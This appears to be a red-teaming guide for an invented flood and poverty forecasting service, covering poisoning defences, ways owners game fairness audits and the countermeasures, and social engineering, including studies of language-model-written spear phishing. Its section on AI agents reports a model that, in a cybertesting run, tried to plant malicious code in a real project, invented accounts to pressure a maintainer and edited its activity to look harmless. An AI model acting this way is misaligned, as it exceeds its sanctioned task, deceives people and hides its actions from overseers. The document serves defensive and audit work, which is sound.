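Agencies that train a shared model without exchanging their records can use a different defence. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) gives each participant's update a weight proportional to η − F, where F is the equal opportunity gap of that participant's model and η is a number slightly above 1. Suppose three districts have gaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and η is 1.01. The third district's weight is 0.41 / (0.81 + 0.81 + 0.41), or about 20%, instead of the one third it would have under equal weighting.

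On credit card data from Taiwan, Fairis reduced an attacker's weight by 41% when the attack lowered accuracy by less than one point, and by 54% when it lowered accuracy by about four points. On the Adult dataset, Fairis gave every attacker except the strongest slightly more than an equal share of the weight, because the honest participants' models were unfair too. Fairis also relies on participants to report their gaps honestly, which a dishonest district has an incentive not to do. Trivedi and colleagues consider an older method, FairTrade, the strongest published defence against this kind of attack, but they did not compare Fairis with it directly.

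Many of the poisoned rows in the anchoring attack and in Chan and Tong's attack are copies of real records with a different label. A search for households that match in every trait but differ in recorded poverty would probably find them. An attacker could evade the search by varying a few traits, and if the questionnaire is short, the search will also flag some genuine records.

### Which alarm sounds first?

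A team can test the flood service by adding a small, recorded set of poisoned rows to a copy of the survey and retraining the model on it. Anchoring is a good first attack because it needs no gradients. The team should try several amounts of poison and record when each of the owner's alarms goes off.

Suppose the owner investigates whenever accuracy falls by 2 points or either gap between the groups exceeds 5 points. The results might look like this.

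| Poisoned rows per 1,000 real ones | Accuracy | Fairness gap | Equal opportunity gap | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.0% | 0 points | 0 points | None |
| 10 | 86.9% | 1 point | 3 points | None |
| 30 | 86.6% | 3 points | 9 points | Equal opportunity |
| 50 | 86.2% | 6 points | 17 points | Both gaps |
| 100 | 85.7% | 10 points | 29 points | Both gaps |

The accuracy alarm never sounds, even when the attack with 100 rows moves 160 payments from the minority to the majority. Without alarms for individual groups, the owner would not notice the attack, and an alarm for the fairness gap alone would miss the attack with 30 rows.

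The team must measure accuracy and the equal opportunity gap on clean records not used in training. If the owner sets aside a random fifth of the poisoned survey for testing, the test records will contain poison too, and predictions that match false answers will be counted as correct. The fairness gap doesn't depend on survey answers about poverty, so the owner can calculate it for all 10,000 households as soon as the ranking is ready.

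The team should also run a control that adds the same number of rows with random labels. If this produces similar gaps, the service is vulnerable to careless data entry as well as to attackers. Finally, the team should run the owner's usual data filter on the poisoned survey and count how many real minority households the filter removes. If it catches 40 of 50 planted rows but also deletes 60 of the 200 real minority households, the owner needs a better filter for the real survey.

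## Can a system pass a fairness test while it still excludes people?

A system can pass a fairness test and still exclude people, even if nobody cheats. The auditor may check too few households to notice a gap, or compare groups so broad that they hide the exclusion of a smaller group within them. A dishonest owner can also give the auditor a flattering sample, show the auditor different answers from those real applicants get, or improve the measured number without helping anyone.

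Here the suspect is the system's owner, who was the victim in the poisoning attacks. The owner might cheat on the fairness test because, for example, a donor funds only services that pass. The red team therefore works partly as an auditor.

### When the sample is too small

Suppose the invented flood service pays 22% of majority households and 12% of minority households, as it did after the poisoning attack. An auditor without the full payment list checks n households in each group. The standard error, the typical random error in the measured gap, is

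√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. With 100 households in each group, the standard error is 5.3 points, so the 10-point gap is 1.9 standard errors. The usual 5% level, which accepts a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, requires 1.96. The auditor would miss this gap about half the time. With 400 households in each group, the gap is 3.8 standard errors and the auditor would miss it only about 3% of the time.

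An owner who sets the audit's budget can get a pass by keeping the sample too small to reveal a gap. To prevent this, the team should decide beforehand how large a gap matters and choose a sample that would probably reveal it. An 80% chance of detecting a gap between 22% and 12% requires about 220 households per group, while the same chance of detecting a gap between 20% and 15% requires about 900.

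An auditor with the complete payment list can calculate the fairness gap without sampling error, but still needs a survey to estimate the equal opportunity gap.

### Groups hidden inside larger groups

In this invented example, the service pays 20% of rural households, 20% of urban ones, 20% of households headed by widows and 20% of all others.

| | Rural | Urban | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headed by a widow | 25 of 500 (5%) | 175 of 500 (35%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
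| Others | 975 of 4,500 (22%) | 825 of 4,500 (18%) | 1,800 of 9,000 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) |

The service shows no gap when tested by location or by widowhood separately, but a test that combines the two shows that it pays only 5% of rural widows.

Some fairness measures understate a small group's gap because they multiply it by the group's share of the population. Rural widows are 16 points behind everyone else but make up 5% of households, so their weighted gap is 0.8 points. An owner who investigates only gaps above 5 points would ignore it.

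*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed limit with a test that accounts for group size. For large groups, the test uses a standard error much like the one above. For small groups, it starts by treating every combination of selection rates as equally plausible, updates this with the observed counts, and simulates many gaps that fit the result. If the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero, the test reports a violation.

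Some groups are too small for any such test. Ferrara and colleagues find that if a system refuses 90% of all applicants, a group whose members are all refused needs at least 35 members before the test can show discrimination. Thirty-five refusals in a row would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵). A random sample of 400 households from the valley would include only about 20 rural widows, and the service would typically have paid one of them. If it paid rural widows at the same 20% rate as everybody else, it would still pay one or none of the 20 about 7% of the time.

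The team should therefore sample extra households from the groups it is worried about. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a simulation with a planted gap of 15 points. A statistical test confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. When the test can't confirm a gap for a small group, the paper recommends reporting the result as unresolved and looking for other evidence, such as which traits the system uses and how staff apply the rules. For rural widows, the team might find that the office registers households only under a man's name.

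Testing many combinations produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, 40 fair comparisons would produce two on average. It helps to choose a short list of groups in advance with people who know the valley, and to check any surprising result on new data.

### Samples chosen by the owner

A large sample is of little use if the owner chose the households. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, found that an owner can sometimes assemble a sample that meets a fairness target and still passes statistical checks of whether it represents the full data. They advise auditors not to let the owner choose the sample freely, and to keep the right to see the full dataset or request more records. Combining several checks helps, but they consider sample size the most effective protection, because a larger sample makes hidden selection harder.

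In the flood service, the team should draw the households itself, from the full list.

### Why an owner can satisfy a black-box audit

Many auditors can only submit records and see the decisions. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies what such an auditor can learn if the owner can replace the model after the audit. The new model must give the same answers on the audited records, because the auditor could submit them again, but it can give different answers on any other record.

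The result depends on the model's capacity, meaning how many different sets of answers it can fit. If it can fit any set at all, the answers on audited records reveal nothing about the rest. Let s₁ and s₀ be the shares of the two groups that the auditor has checked. The fairness gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the widest range still possible after the audit is

2 − (s₁ + s₀)

An auditor who checks 10% of each group reduces that range from 2 to 1.8. The formula depends only on the number of records checked, so no method of choosing records can do better than random sampling.

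Suppose the flood service pays 20% of each group during an audit of 320 majority and 80 minority households, so about 16 minority households receive money. After the audit, the owner could repeat every answer the auditor saw and still pay only those 16 minority households, along with 1,984 majority ones. The gap between the groups' payment rates would be 24 percentage points, one point below the maximum that the fixed budget allows.

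The proof covers yes-or-no decisions and two groups, and assumes that the auditor knows what type of model the owner uses. Simpler models are easier to audit because they can't fit every set of answers. In tests on three datasets, linear models allowed little manipulation on the two larger ones, while some tree-based models allowed almost the maximum possible on two of the three. Choosing the most manipulable version of a model instead of the most accurate one lowered accuracy by less than 1%, except for decision trees and linear models on a dataset of 395 students. An honest owner who picked the most accurate version would usually get a model that is easy to audit. The danger comes from owners who choose their model with the audit in mind, and Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

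Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate that such an owner can always widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s, where N is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap, B is the number of records audited and s is the size of the larger group. Take two groups of 100 people with half of each selected. Reversing the 50 refusals in one group and the 50 acceptances in the other would widen the gap, so N is 100. After an audit of 40 people, the owner can still add at least 60 points, even if the auditor chose those 40 as well as possible. This guaranteed minimum reaches zero only when the audit covers 100 people, half of the population. In the experiments, the owner had less freedom than this because real models couldn't fit every set of answers.

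### Comparing the answers with private knowledge

An owner may also give the auditor false answers without changing the model used on real applicants. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the auditor collect some records with known correct answers and keep them private. The auditor then checks whether the owner's answers are both fair and about as accurate as a good model's.

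Comparing a service's answers with survey data can expose manipulation because making the answers look equal often means making some of them wrong. Suppose an auditor has surveyed 100 households in each of two villages and found 30 poor households in one and 10 in the other. A perfectly accurate service would pay 30% of households in the first village and 10% in the second. To report equal rates, the owner would have to change at least 20 of the 200 answers, making at least 10% of them wrong. If good models usually get 4% wrong, the auditor has grounds for suspicion.

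The method fails if the owner knows the auditor's data, because the owner can then prepare answers that are fair and plausible. A fresh survey is therefore a better choice than a public census file. The method also fails if the correct answers show no gap between the groups. This is a serious limitation for the flood service, where a quarter of the majority and a quarter of the minority are poor. False answers that treated the two groups equally could look more accurate than the service's real decisions.

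Even under better conditions, the auditor has to tolerate the errors an honest owner's model would make, and a dishonest owner can hide changes among them. In tests on US employment records and photographs of celebrities, owners could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues raised the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, but this prevented the hiding only for the easy task of judging whether a celebrity was smiling. Owners could hide more changes on harder tasks, and predicting poverty is probably one of those.

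### Hiding the auditor's queries

A system's owner who knows which records the auditor will check can correct those and leave the rest unchanged. According to a 2025 Reuters report cited in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements. It ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements they returned, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

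Very few changes may be enough. In an audit of 400 records, split equally between two groups, changing two answers hides a gap of one percentage point. The August 2026 protocol makes this harder by concealing the auditor's choice:

1. The owner and the auditor agree on a large set of records, for example 2,000 households.
2. The owner decides every case and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so that later changes would show.
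3. The auditor retrieves 400 answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents the owner from learning which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the fairness gap and compares a few of the answers with decisions already obtained elsewhere, such as through the public service.

The comparisons in the last step expose a false answer. If the owner has changed a share f of the answers, and each of k check queries has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − qf)ᵏ. The table gives the calculated chance of detection with 50 check queries when an owner tries to hide half of the original gap.

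| Data | Original gap | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 16.4 points | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, by gender | 14.8 points | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 2.8 points | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 0.8 points | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection roughly doubles for small gaps because the calculation assumes that owners behave differently in the two audits. An owner who knows the queries removes half of the gap on those records, while one who doesn't know them removes the whole gap across the larger set to avoid failing by bad luck. The theorem behind the protocol gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with a chosen probability, but it doesn't prove that an owner needs that many. An owner who accepted more risk of failing might change fewer answers and be harder to catch.

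Retrieving an answer takes little computing time. It took about a millisecond from a database large enough for roughly a million yes-or-no decisions, and less than four seconds from an 8-gibibyte database. The owner can leave the model unchanged but must cooperate and decide many more cases than the auditor will see.

The owner also knows the agreed set, so it could treat those 2,000 households fairly and everyone else unfairly. The flood service can reduce this risk by putting all 10,000 households in the set. The team would then compare the answers it retrieves with the payments those households received.

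All of this assumes an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an auditor who colludes with the owner, and points out that a cryptographic proof can show that a calculation is correct even if the auditor didn't use the model's real answers. Its system uses several auditors who report over many rounds, so that honest auditors can check new reports against past ones.

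### Scoring the worst of several equivalent cases

A system's owner can sometimes improve a score without reducing the harm it is supposed to measure. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) study this problem for platforms that recommend content to children. If an automated detector scores a harmful post at 0.95 but a reworded version at only 0.15, the platform can show the reworded version and report an improvement.

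Their solution is for the auditor to publish groups of equivalent versions and give every version the highest score in its group. Both versions of the post now score 0.95, so switching between them gains nothing. The guarantee is

harmful share ≤ M/α + η

Here M is the platform's average score after this change. To find α, the auditor takes the highest score in each harmful group and picks the lowest of these. The last term, η, allows for mistakes in the grouping and labelling. If M is at most 0.20, α is 0.85 and there are no mistakes, at most 23.5% of what the platform shows can be harmful.

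Burnat and Davidson tested three scoring methods on an invented catalogue. The platform maximised its own benefit, such as viewing time, while keeping its average score at or below 0.20.

| Score given to each version | Harmful share | Benefit to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 100% | 0.820 |
| Average of its group | 14.6% | 0.683 |
| Highest in its group | 7.4% | 0.672 |

The strictest scoring reduced the platform's benefit by 18%. It also requires careful preparation. The guarantee doesn't cover versions outside the published groups, and it becomes useless if the detector misses every version of some harmful item. For example, if the highest score in one harmful group is only 0.05, the formula gives an upper limit of 400%. A low average rate of labelling errors isn't enough, because the platform can concentrate on the few items the auditor labelled wrongly.

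A red team could apply the idea to the poverty ranking, although the study didn't test that use. A widow who lives in her son's compound might be recorded as a separate household or as part of his. Suppose the service would pay 60 of 100 poor widows under the description the owner submits for the test, but only 35 under both descriptions. The exclusion error is 40% under the owner's description and 65% if each widow is recorded in the way that is worse for her. The second figure may overstate the harm if interviewers rarely use the other description, so the team should report both figures.

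### What the team should demand

The team needs access to more than a query interface, and it should settle this with the owner before the test begins.

| What the team should demand | What it can't establish without this |
|---|---|
| Its own sample, drawn from the full household list | Whether the tested households resemble the rest of the valley |
| Logs of all real decisions, with dates and model versions | Whether applicants get the treatment that the auditor saw |
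| The same cases through the public route and the audit route | Whether the owner gives the auditor special answers |
| Group details that can be combined, such as location and widowhood | Whether a small group loses out inside larger ones |
| An independent survey of need | Whether the people whom the service refused were poor |

For the matched cases, the team should take households that already have a decision from the public route and submit the same records through the audit route. Made-up applicants could push real families off the payment list. The team also has to use the same model version and the same list of competing households, because the ranking depends on both.

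If the owner altered two of the 400 audit answers, matching a random 100 against the log would catch at least one alteration only 44% of the time. With the full log, the team can match all 400. It should then check the log itself by asking a random sample of households what they received.

The owner may refuse some of this access for legal reasons, since household records are sensitive. An independent analyst could then run the team's calculations on the owner's premises and release only the totals. If the owner offers only a query interface, the team can report the gap in the answers it received, with the date and the margin of error, but it can't certify that the service treats real applicants the same way.

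## Can the people who run the system be tricked into a wrong decision?

An attacker can trick the people who run a forecasting system into a wrong decision, sometimes with a single message. In January 2018, a recording led an officer in Hawaii to warn the whole state of a missile that didn't exist, although nobody had meant to deceive him. In a 2026 experiment at a German university, about one in ten staff clicked a link in an email that a language model had written for them personally.

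In a social engineering attack, the attacker tricks people who already have access to the gauges, the training data or the model, so the attacker doesn't need direct access.

### Which decisions could an attacker aim at?

In the invented flood service, staff make at least five kinds of decision that would be useful to an attacker.

| Decision | False claim that might prompt it | Possible result |
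|---|---|---|
| Accept a new data source | A partner agency has replaced a gauge | The attacker's readings enter the forecast |
| Switch off a check | Quality control is rejecting good readings | Tampered readings get through |
| Override a forecast | The dam operator knows something the model doesn't | Cash goes out in a dry week, or stays in the fund before a flood |
| Issue or withdraw a warning | A senior official has already approved it | People leave home for nothing, or stay when they should leave |
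| Give up a password | An account is about to expire | The attacker acts in the officer's name |

For example, the shopkeeper could phone the duty officer on a day when the forecast is 52%, claim to work at the dam and say it will soon release water. Staff can't refuse all such requests and reports, because partners sometimes replace gauges and dam operators sometimes call with real news.

### The Hawaii missile alert

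*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the preliminary findings of the US communications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Early on 13 January 2018, the night shift at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency completed a missile drill without trouble. The night supervisor then decided to repeat the drill with the day shift during the shift change, when it is difficult to respond, and didn't tell the officers beforehand. The day supervisor had heard about the drill but thought it was for the departing officers, and so wasn't there to supervise it.

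The night supervisor phoned the day shift, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording to three officers over a speakerphone. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also included the sentence "this is not a drill", which came from the script for a real alert. One officer later wrote that he heard that sentence but not the word "exercise".

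He chose the live alert from a menu that also listed test alerts. The confirmation prompt had the same wording as the one for a test, and he clicked yes. Other officers in the room knew it was a drill, but no rule required him to check with a colleague.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The supervisor plays the recording |
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert to phones, televisions and radios |
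| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency stops further transmission, which doesn't recall messages already delivered |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on social media that there is no threat |
| 8:30 | The agency phones the federal emergency agency, FEMA, to agree on the type of correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction through the alert systems |

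The agency knew about the mistake within two minutes but took 38 minutes to correct it on the channels that had carried the alert. The agency had never planned for a false alert, so staff had to work out the procedure and write the correction after the alert had gone out.

The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so it couldn't establish whether he believed a missile was coming or had clicked the wrong item. His accurate memory of the sentence "this is not a drill" supports his account. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only the first officer had misunderstood. But the recording in this accident contained the word "exercise" six times. An attacker's message would contain no such clue, so a second officer who heard it might believe it too.

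### How often staff click

Phishing uses fake messages to get people to click a link, reveal a password or run a program. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the 7,741 staff of a German university.

Their program searched the web for each person's email address and read the first five pages it found. Small language models then summarised the person's work and interests, chose a plausible sender and wrote an email, all for about 3 cents. For comparison, a researcher with phishing expertise wrote 100 personal emails, spending seven minutes on each.

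| Email | Delivered | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, by language models | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personal, by a researcher | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by a language model | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0% of emails sent and conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. Part of that difference arose because most people who got a generic email had no public information online, and such people clicked less often. Among staff with public information, about 7% clicked the language model's generic email and 5% clicked the human-written one. For similar people, personalisation therefore raised the click rate by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.

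More information about a person didn't help the attacker. About 12% of people with short or medium-length profiles clicked, but about 6% of people with the longest profiles did. The models reused less of the long profiles in their emails, and people with a large public presence may also be more careful.

A real attack could do better or worse than this exercise. The university let the emails past its spam filter, which made the attack easier. But it had also warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the researchers used modest models.

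Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found much higher click rates among 101 participants. Expert-written and fully automated emails each had a 54% click rate, compared with 12% for arbitrary phishing emails. With about 25 people in each group, the 54% could be off by 20 points either way. These participants also clicked on ordinary phishing about three times as often as the university staff, so the two studies' rates aren't directly comparable.

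An attacker usually needs only one person to click a phishing link. If the flood service has 20 staff and each clicks independently with a probability of 4%, the chance that at least one clicks is 56%. If each person's probability is 10%, that chance rises to 88%.

Personal details may also make staff less likely to raise the alarm. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 US workers emails that used increasing amounts of information about their jobs. The workers knew the emails were fake. The odds that a worker chose to open the link rose by 28% with each of three increases in detail, roughly doubling overall. As the detail increased, workers who chose not to click were also less likely to say they would report the email, which can protect the whole office, and more likely to say they would delete it.

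People became suspicious when details were wrong or didn't suit the channel. An attacker who guesses at the flood service's routines therefore risks raising suspicion, but a former employee would already know them.

### What happens after somebody clicks

In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of two red-team exercises it had run simultaneously on organisations that provide essential services. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the team got into a government services body through a web application that still had its default passwords. The team could then send phishing emails from a trusted internal address, which got it onto four workstations. Nobody responded, and the team eventually read the security staff's email to see whether anyone had noticed.

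At the other organisation, a water and wastewater operator, staff caught the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that this stopped those attempts from going further. According to IntelFusions, the team still took control of the Windows network at both organisations and reached the systems they considered most sensitive.

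In an earlier three-month exercise, CISA's red team used spear phishing to reach two workstations at a large organisation with mature security, and moved between several of its sites (CISA, 2023). The CyberWire's *CISA red-teams critical infrastructure* (2023) reports that the team didn't get into the sensitive business systems, partly because of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The team also ran short of time, which might not have stopped a real attacker.

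A flood service should therefore assume that somebody will eventually click a malicious link. It can limit the damage by ensuring that no single account can add a data source, switch off quality control and also release money.

### Pressure from an AI agent

An AI agent can now attempt to deceive someone over several days, which used to require a patient person. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, the task of finding protected data in a simulated network. The model instead tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake accounts to press one of them into accepting the code, as AISI (2026) described in October. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

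The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. Ten of the runs included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had given the models open internet access and switched off safeguards against cyberattacks. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone or specifically forbidden it to.

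The model may have thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation and found that the model often reasoned this way, but on invalid grounds. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

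In simulated tests reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), another model, from OpenAI, took a slower approach. It created fake identities and submitted harmless contributions before malicious ones. An attacker could use this approach against the flood service by supplying accurate readings for a month and then asking staff to exempt the source from quality control.

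These cases show that an AI agent can research a target, invent several people and keep pressuring the target, but not how often this works on a trained duty officer. Because of this risk, a red team that uses an AI agent to write test messages should keep it offline and have a person approve each message before it goes out. Czybik and colleagues reviewed all their emails by hand and removed four.

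### Following a wrong forecast or overriding a right one

The team can use the replica to measure two errors by duty officers that the click rate in a phishing test doesn't measure. An officer who trusts the model too much will let a false forecast of 64% stand, and one who trusts it too little may override a true forecast of 64% after a persuasive phone call.

Suppose eight officers each work through 20 past days. The team has falsified the forecast on half of the days so that it falls on the wrong side of 60%. A team member also phones the officer and argues for the wrong decision on half of the days with a falsified forecast and half of the days with an unaltered one. The officers know that this is a rehearsal but not which forecasts are false. Each cell in the table covers 40 decisions.

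| Forecast shown | Wrong decisions without a call | Wrong decisions with a call |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 5% (officer overrides it) | 25% |
| Falsified | 55% (officer follows it) | 70% |

In this invented result, the call makes officers five times as likely to override a genuine forecast. But they follow more than half of the falsified forecasts even without a call, which is the larger problem. The team needs both rows because the first row alone would show no mistakes for an officer who accepted every forecast, including all the falsified ones.

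The team should judge each decision against the forecast calculated from untampered data, not against the later weather, because a dry week can follow even a justified alarm. Officers also need other evidence to check the forecast against, such as raw gauge readings or weather radar. If they have none, following the forecast is reasonable, and the fault is in the information the service gives them.

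Officers who expect half the forecasts to be false will be unusually suspicious, so the real rate of over-reliance is probably higher. Including more days with genuine forecasts would make the rehearsal more realistic, though it would take longer. The team could also repeat the test but have officers write down their own estimates from the gauges before seeing the forecast, and check whether the 55% falls.

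### How to test staff without harming them

A test that deceives staff needs written permission from someone entitled to give it. The document should name the people, dates, accounts and kinds of message that the team may use. Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment within phishing training that the university's administration and staff committee had already approved. They also worked with the data protection and security offices, briefed staff a week beforehand and notified them once it was over.

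The authority should also rule out certain pretexts, the invented stories that make a request believable. Stories about family illness, dismissals or pay rises would cause distress or false hope, and somebody could act on a fake flood warning. The team shouldn't pose as a real outside body, such as the dam operator, without that body's consent. It also shouldn't search through employees' private lives for material.

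Managers should receive the results only as totals. Hawaii Public Radio (2018) reported that the agency in Hawaii dismissed the officer, its head resigned, and the night supervisor faced a possible suspension. Whatever those people deserved after a real alert, a red team has no reason to expose anyone to such consequences for failing a test. People who fear punishment may also hide a real mistake, which gives an attacker more time.

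One person outside the test should be reachable throughout and have the power to stop it immediately. The flood service's test should also stop automatically if, say, the real forecast rises above 30%, because staff would then need to trust their messages and keep their phone lines free.

Any test that involves issuing or withdrawing a warning should be done in an announced rehearsal. Every message should carry the same marker at the beginning and end, and none should contain wording from a real alert. One officer in Hawaii missed such a marker, so rehearsals also need a separate login, a different screen colour and no connection to the public alert system. The supervisors of both shifts should get written notice. Wiley found that other US emergency agencies use unannounced drills only in special circumstances.

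The team can answer some questions without deceiving anyone. Francia and colleagues used a disclosed survey to avoid sending highly personal false messages to real workplaces. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) likewise asked people to rate emails because sending them to their intended targets raised ethical concerns. A survey can show which stories staff find convincing, but not how they would respond when busy at work.

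### Reports matter as much as clicks

With only 20 staff, a click rate is imprecise. If three people click, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. The team should also measure how many people report the message and how quickly the first report arrives. Two tests on the invented service, one before training and one after, might give these results.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
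| Staff who clicked | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Staff who reported the message | 2 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Time to first report | 3 hours | 4 minutes |

The number of clicks hasn't changed, but the service is safer because it can now warn everyone and lock the affected accounts within minutes. This only works if somebody acts on the report, so the team should also time how long it takes to block the sender. At the government body that CISA tested, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones, so the team should count the genuine messages that staff report by mistake and check whether the people who receive the reports can keep up.

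### Second approvals, call-backs and delay

After the false alert, Hawaii's agency began to require two people for both tests and real missile alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). How much such a rule helps depends on whether the second person really checks. Suppose one officer wrongly approves a false request 10% of the time. Two officers who judge it independently would both approve it 1% of the time. If the second officer approves without looking in 80% of cases and checks properly in the rest, the rate is about 8%, close to the rate for one officer.

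The second officer should therefore see the evidence before hearing the first officer's opinion. The team can test this in a rehearsal by having the first officer deliberately approve some false requests and counting how many the second officer stops.

In a call-back, the officer hangs up on anyone who claims to be from the dam and phones the dam on a number from the service's own list. The shopkeeper's story fails, however convincing he is, unless he has an accomplice at the dam or has changed the list. Staff should confirm any change to the list by calling the old number.

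Both defences can delay or block a real warning. If each officer wrongly refuses 2% of genuine alarms, a rule that requires both to agree blocks about 4%. Call-backs may fail in an emergency, when people most need them. After the Hawaii alert, so many people phoned the agency that some calls didn't get through, and the agency reached FEMA only on its second attempt. The flood service should keep a second phone number for each partner and another way to reach them, such as radio.

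Four days before a flood, a half-hour delay for checking does almost no harm, so the service can require two approvals and a call-back before any cash payment. It can require the same before anyone adds a data source or switches off a check, since these changes are rarely urgent. A sudden release from the dam leaves much less time for checking. Suppose the water takes 40 minutes to reach the valley and families need 30 minutes to get to high ground. A second approval that takes 2 minutes still leaves them enough time, but one that takes 15 minutes because the second officer is asleep leaves some families too little.

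For those sudden floods, the service could let one officer issue the warning while a colleague makes the call-back. This is faster but risks more false warnings, so staff need a correction ready to send on the same channels. Withdrawing a warning should still take two people, because an attacker who cancels a real one could leave families in the path of the water. The team should time both procedures during the day and at night, including how long it takes to reach the second officer.

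## How would a team fit these tests into one week, and what would a clean result show?

A team can try the main attacks on the invented flood service in a week if the owner has a replica, recorded data and written permission ready. A clean result would show that those attacks rarely worked under the test conditions. It would show much less about an attacker who can choose when to attack and which gauge and officer to target.

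There seems to be no published account of a one-week red-team exercise on a flood or poverty forecasting system, so the schedule below is only an illustration. Banks have the most detailed public rules for comparison, and their tests take far longer than a week.

### How long the same work takes at a bank

EU law requires the most important banks and some other financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target each firm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* sets out the stages of these tests.

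| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The bank submits the scope of the test | Within 6 months of being notified |
| Outside specialists study likely attackers | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Testers attack the live systems | At least 12 weeks |
| Testers and defenders write reports and replay the attacks together | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attacks |
| The bank submits a summary and a repair plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's approval of both reports |

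A bank that used all the time allowed would need about 60 weeks, even if the authority approved every document on the day it arrived. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) says that banks normally repeat the test at least every three years.

The attacks take months partly because the testers work in secret on systems that customers are using. The defenders don't know about the test, because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual. The flood team can avoid much of this delay because it can replay years of gauge readings overnight on its replica, and the owner can hand over access that a real attacker would have to steal.

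Bank testers who get stuck can receive similar help, called a leg-up. The bank's control team, the few employees who know about the test, may give them a password or other information so they can continue. In a one-week test, nearly every attack starts with a leg-up, and the report should list them all. If the owner gave the team the archive password, the test shows what somebody with that password could do, but not how hard the password is to get.

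In one week, the team can replay two months of slow gauge drift on a replica, but it can't test an attacker who spends a month winning the duty officer's trust. The team also sees the live service in only one season and has little time to research who might want to attack it. Still, a bank-style test would be out of proportion for a small aid programme such as the one in Turkana.

### What has to be ready beforehand

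The owner and the team first agree in writing on what the team may attack, which accounts and data it may use, and who can stop the test. The owner can give permission only for its own systems. If the dam operator owns 30 of the 100 gauges, the team needs the operator's consent to test them. The team also needs a legal basis for using household records.

The European Central Bank lists what a bank's contract with its testers should cover, including confidentiality, secure communication, insurance, and what to do when something goes wrong. Forbidden actions include uncontrolled changes to data, putting critical services at risk, and threatening or bribing employees. The flood service could copy most of this list, but it should add that its testers may never send a payment or a public warning.

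The team also tests the replica by running last season's readings through it and comparing the results with the forecasts the service issued. If the service forecast 64% on a particular day and the replica gives 58%, the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the 60% threshold and would lead to different decisions about the same river. Every result near the threshold would then be in doubt, so the team has to find the cause of the mismatch before the week begins.

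Some data also take too long to collect during the week. A fairness test needs an independent survey of which households are poor. If the team wants 220 households in each of two groups and an interviewer can visit ten a day, the survey takes 44 working days for one interviewer, or about four and a half for ten. It therefore has to start before the test week.

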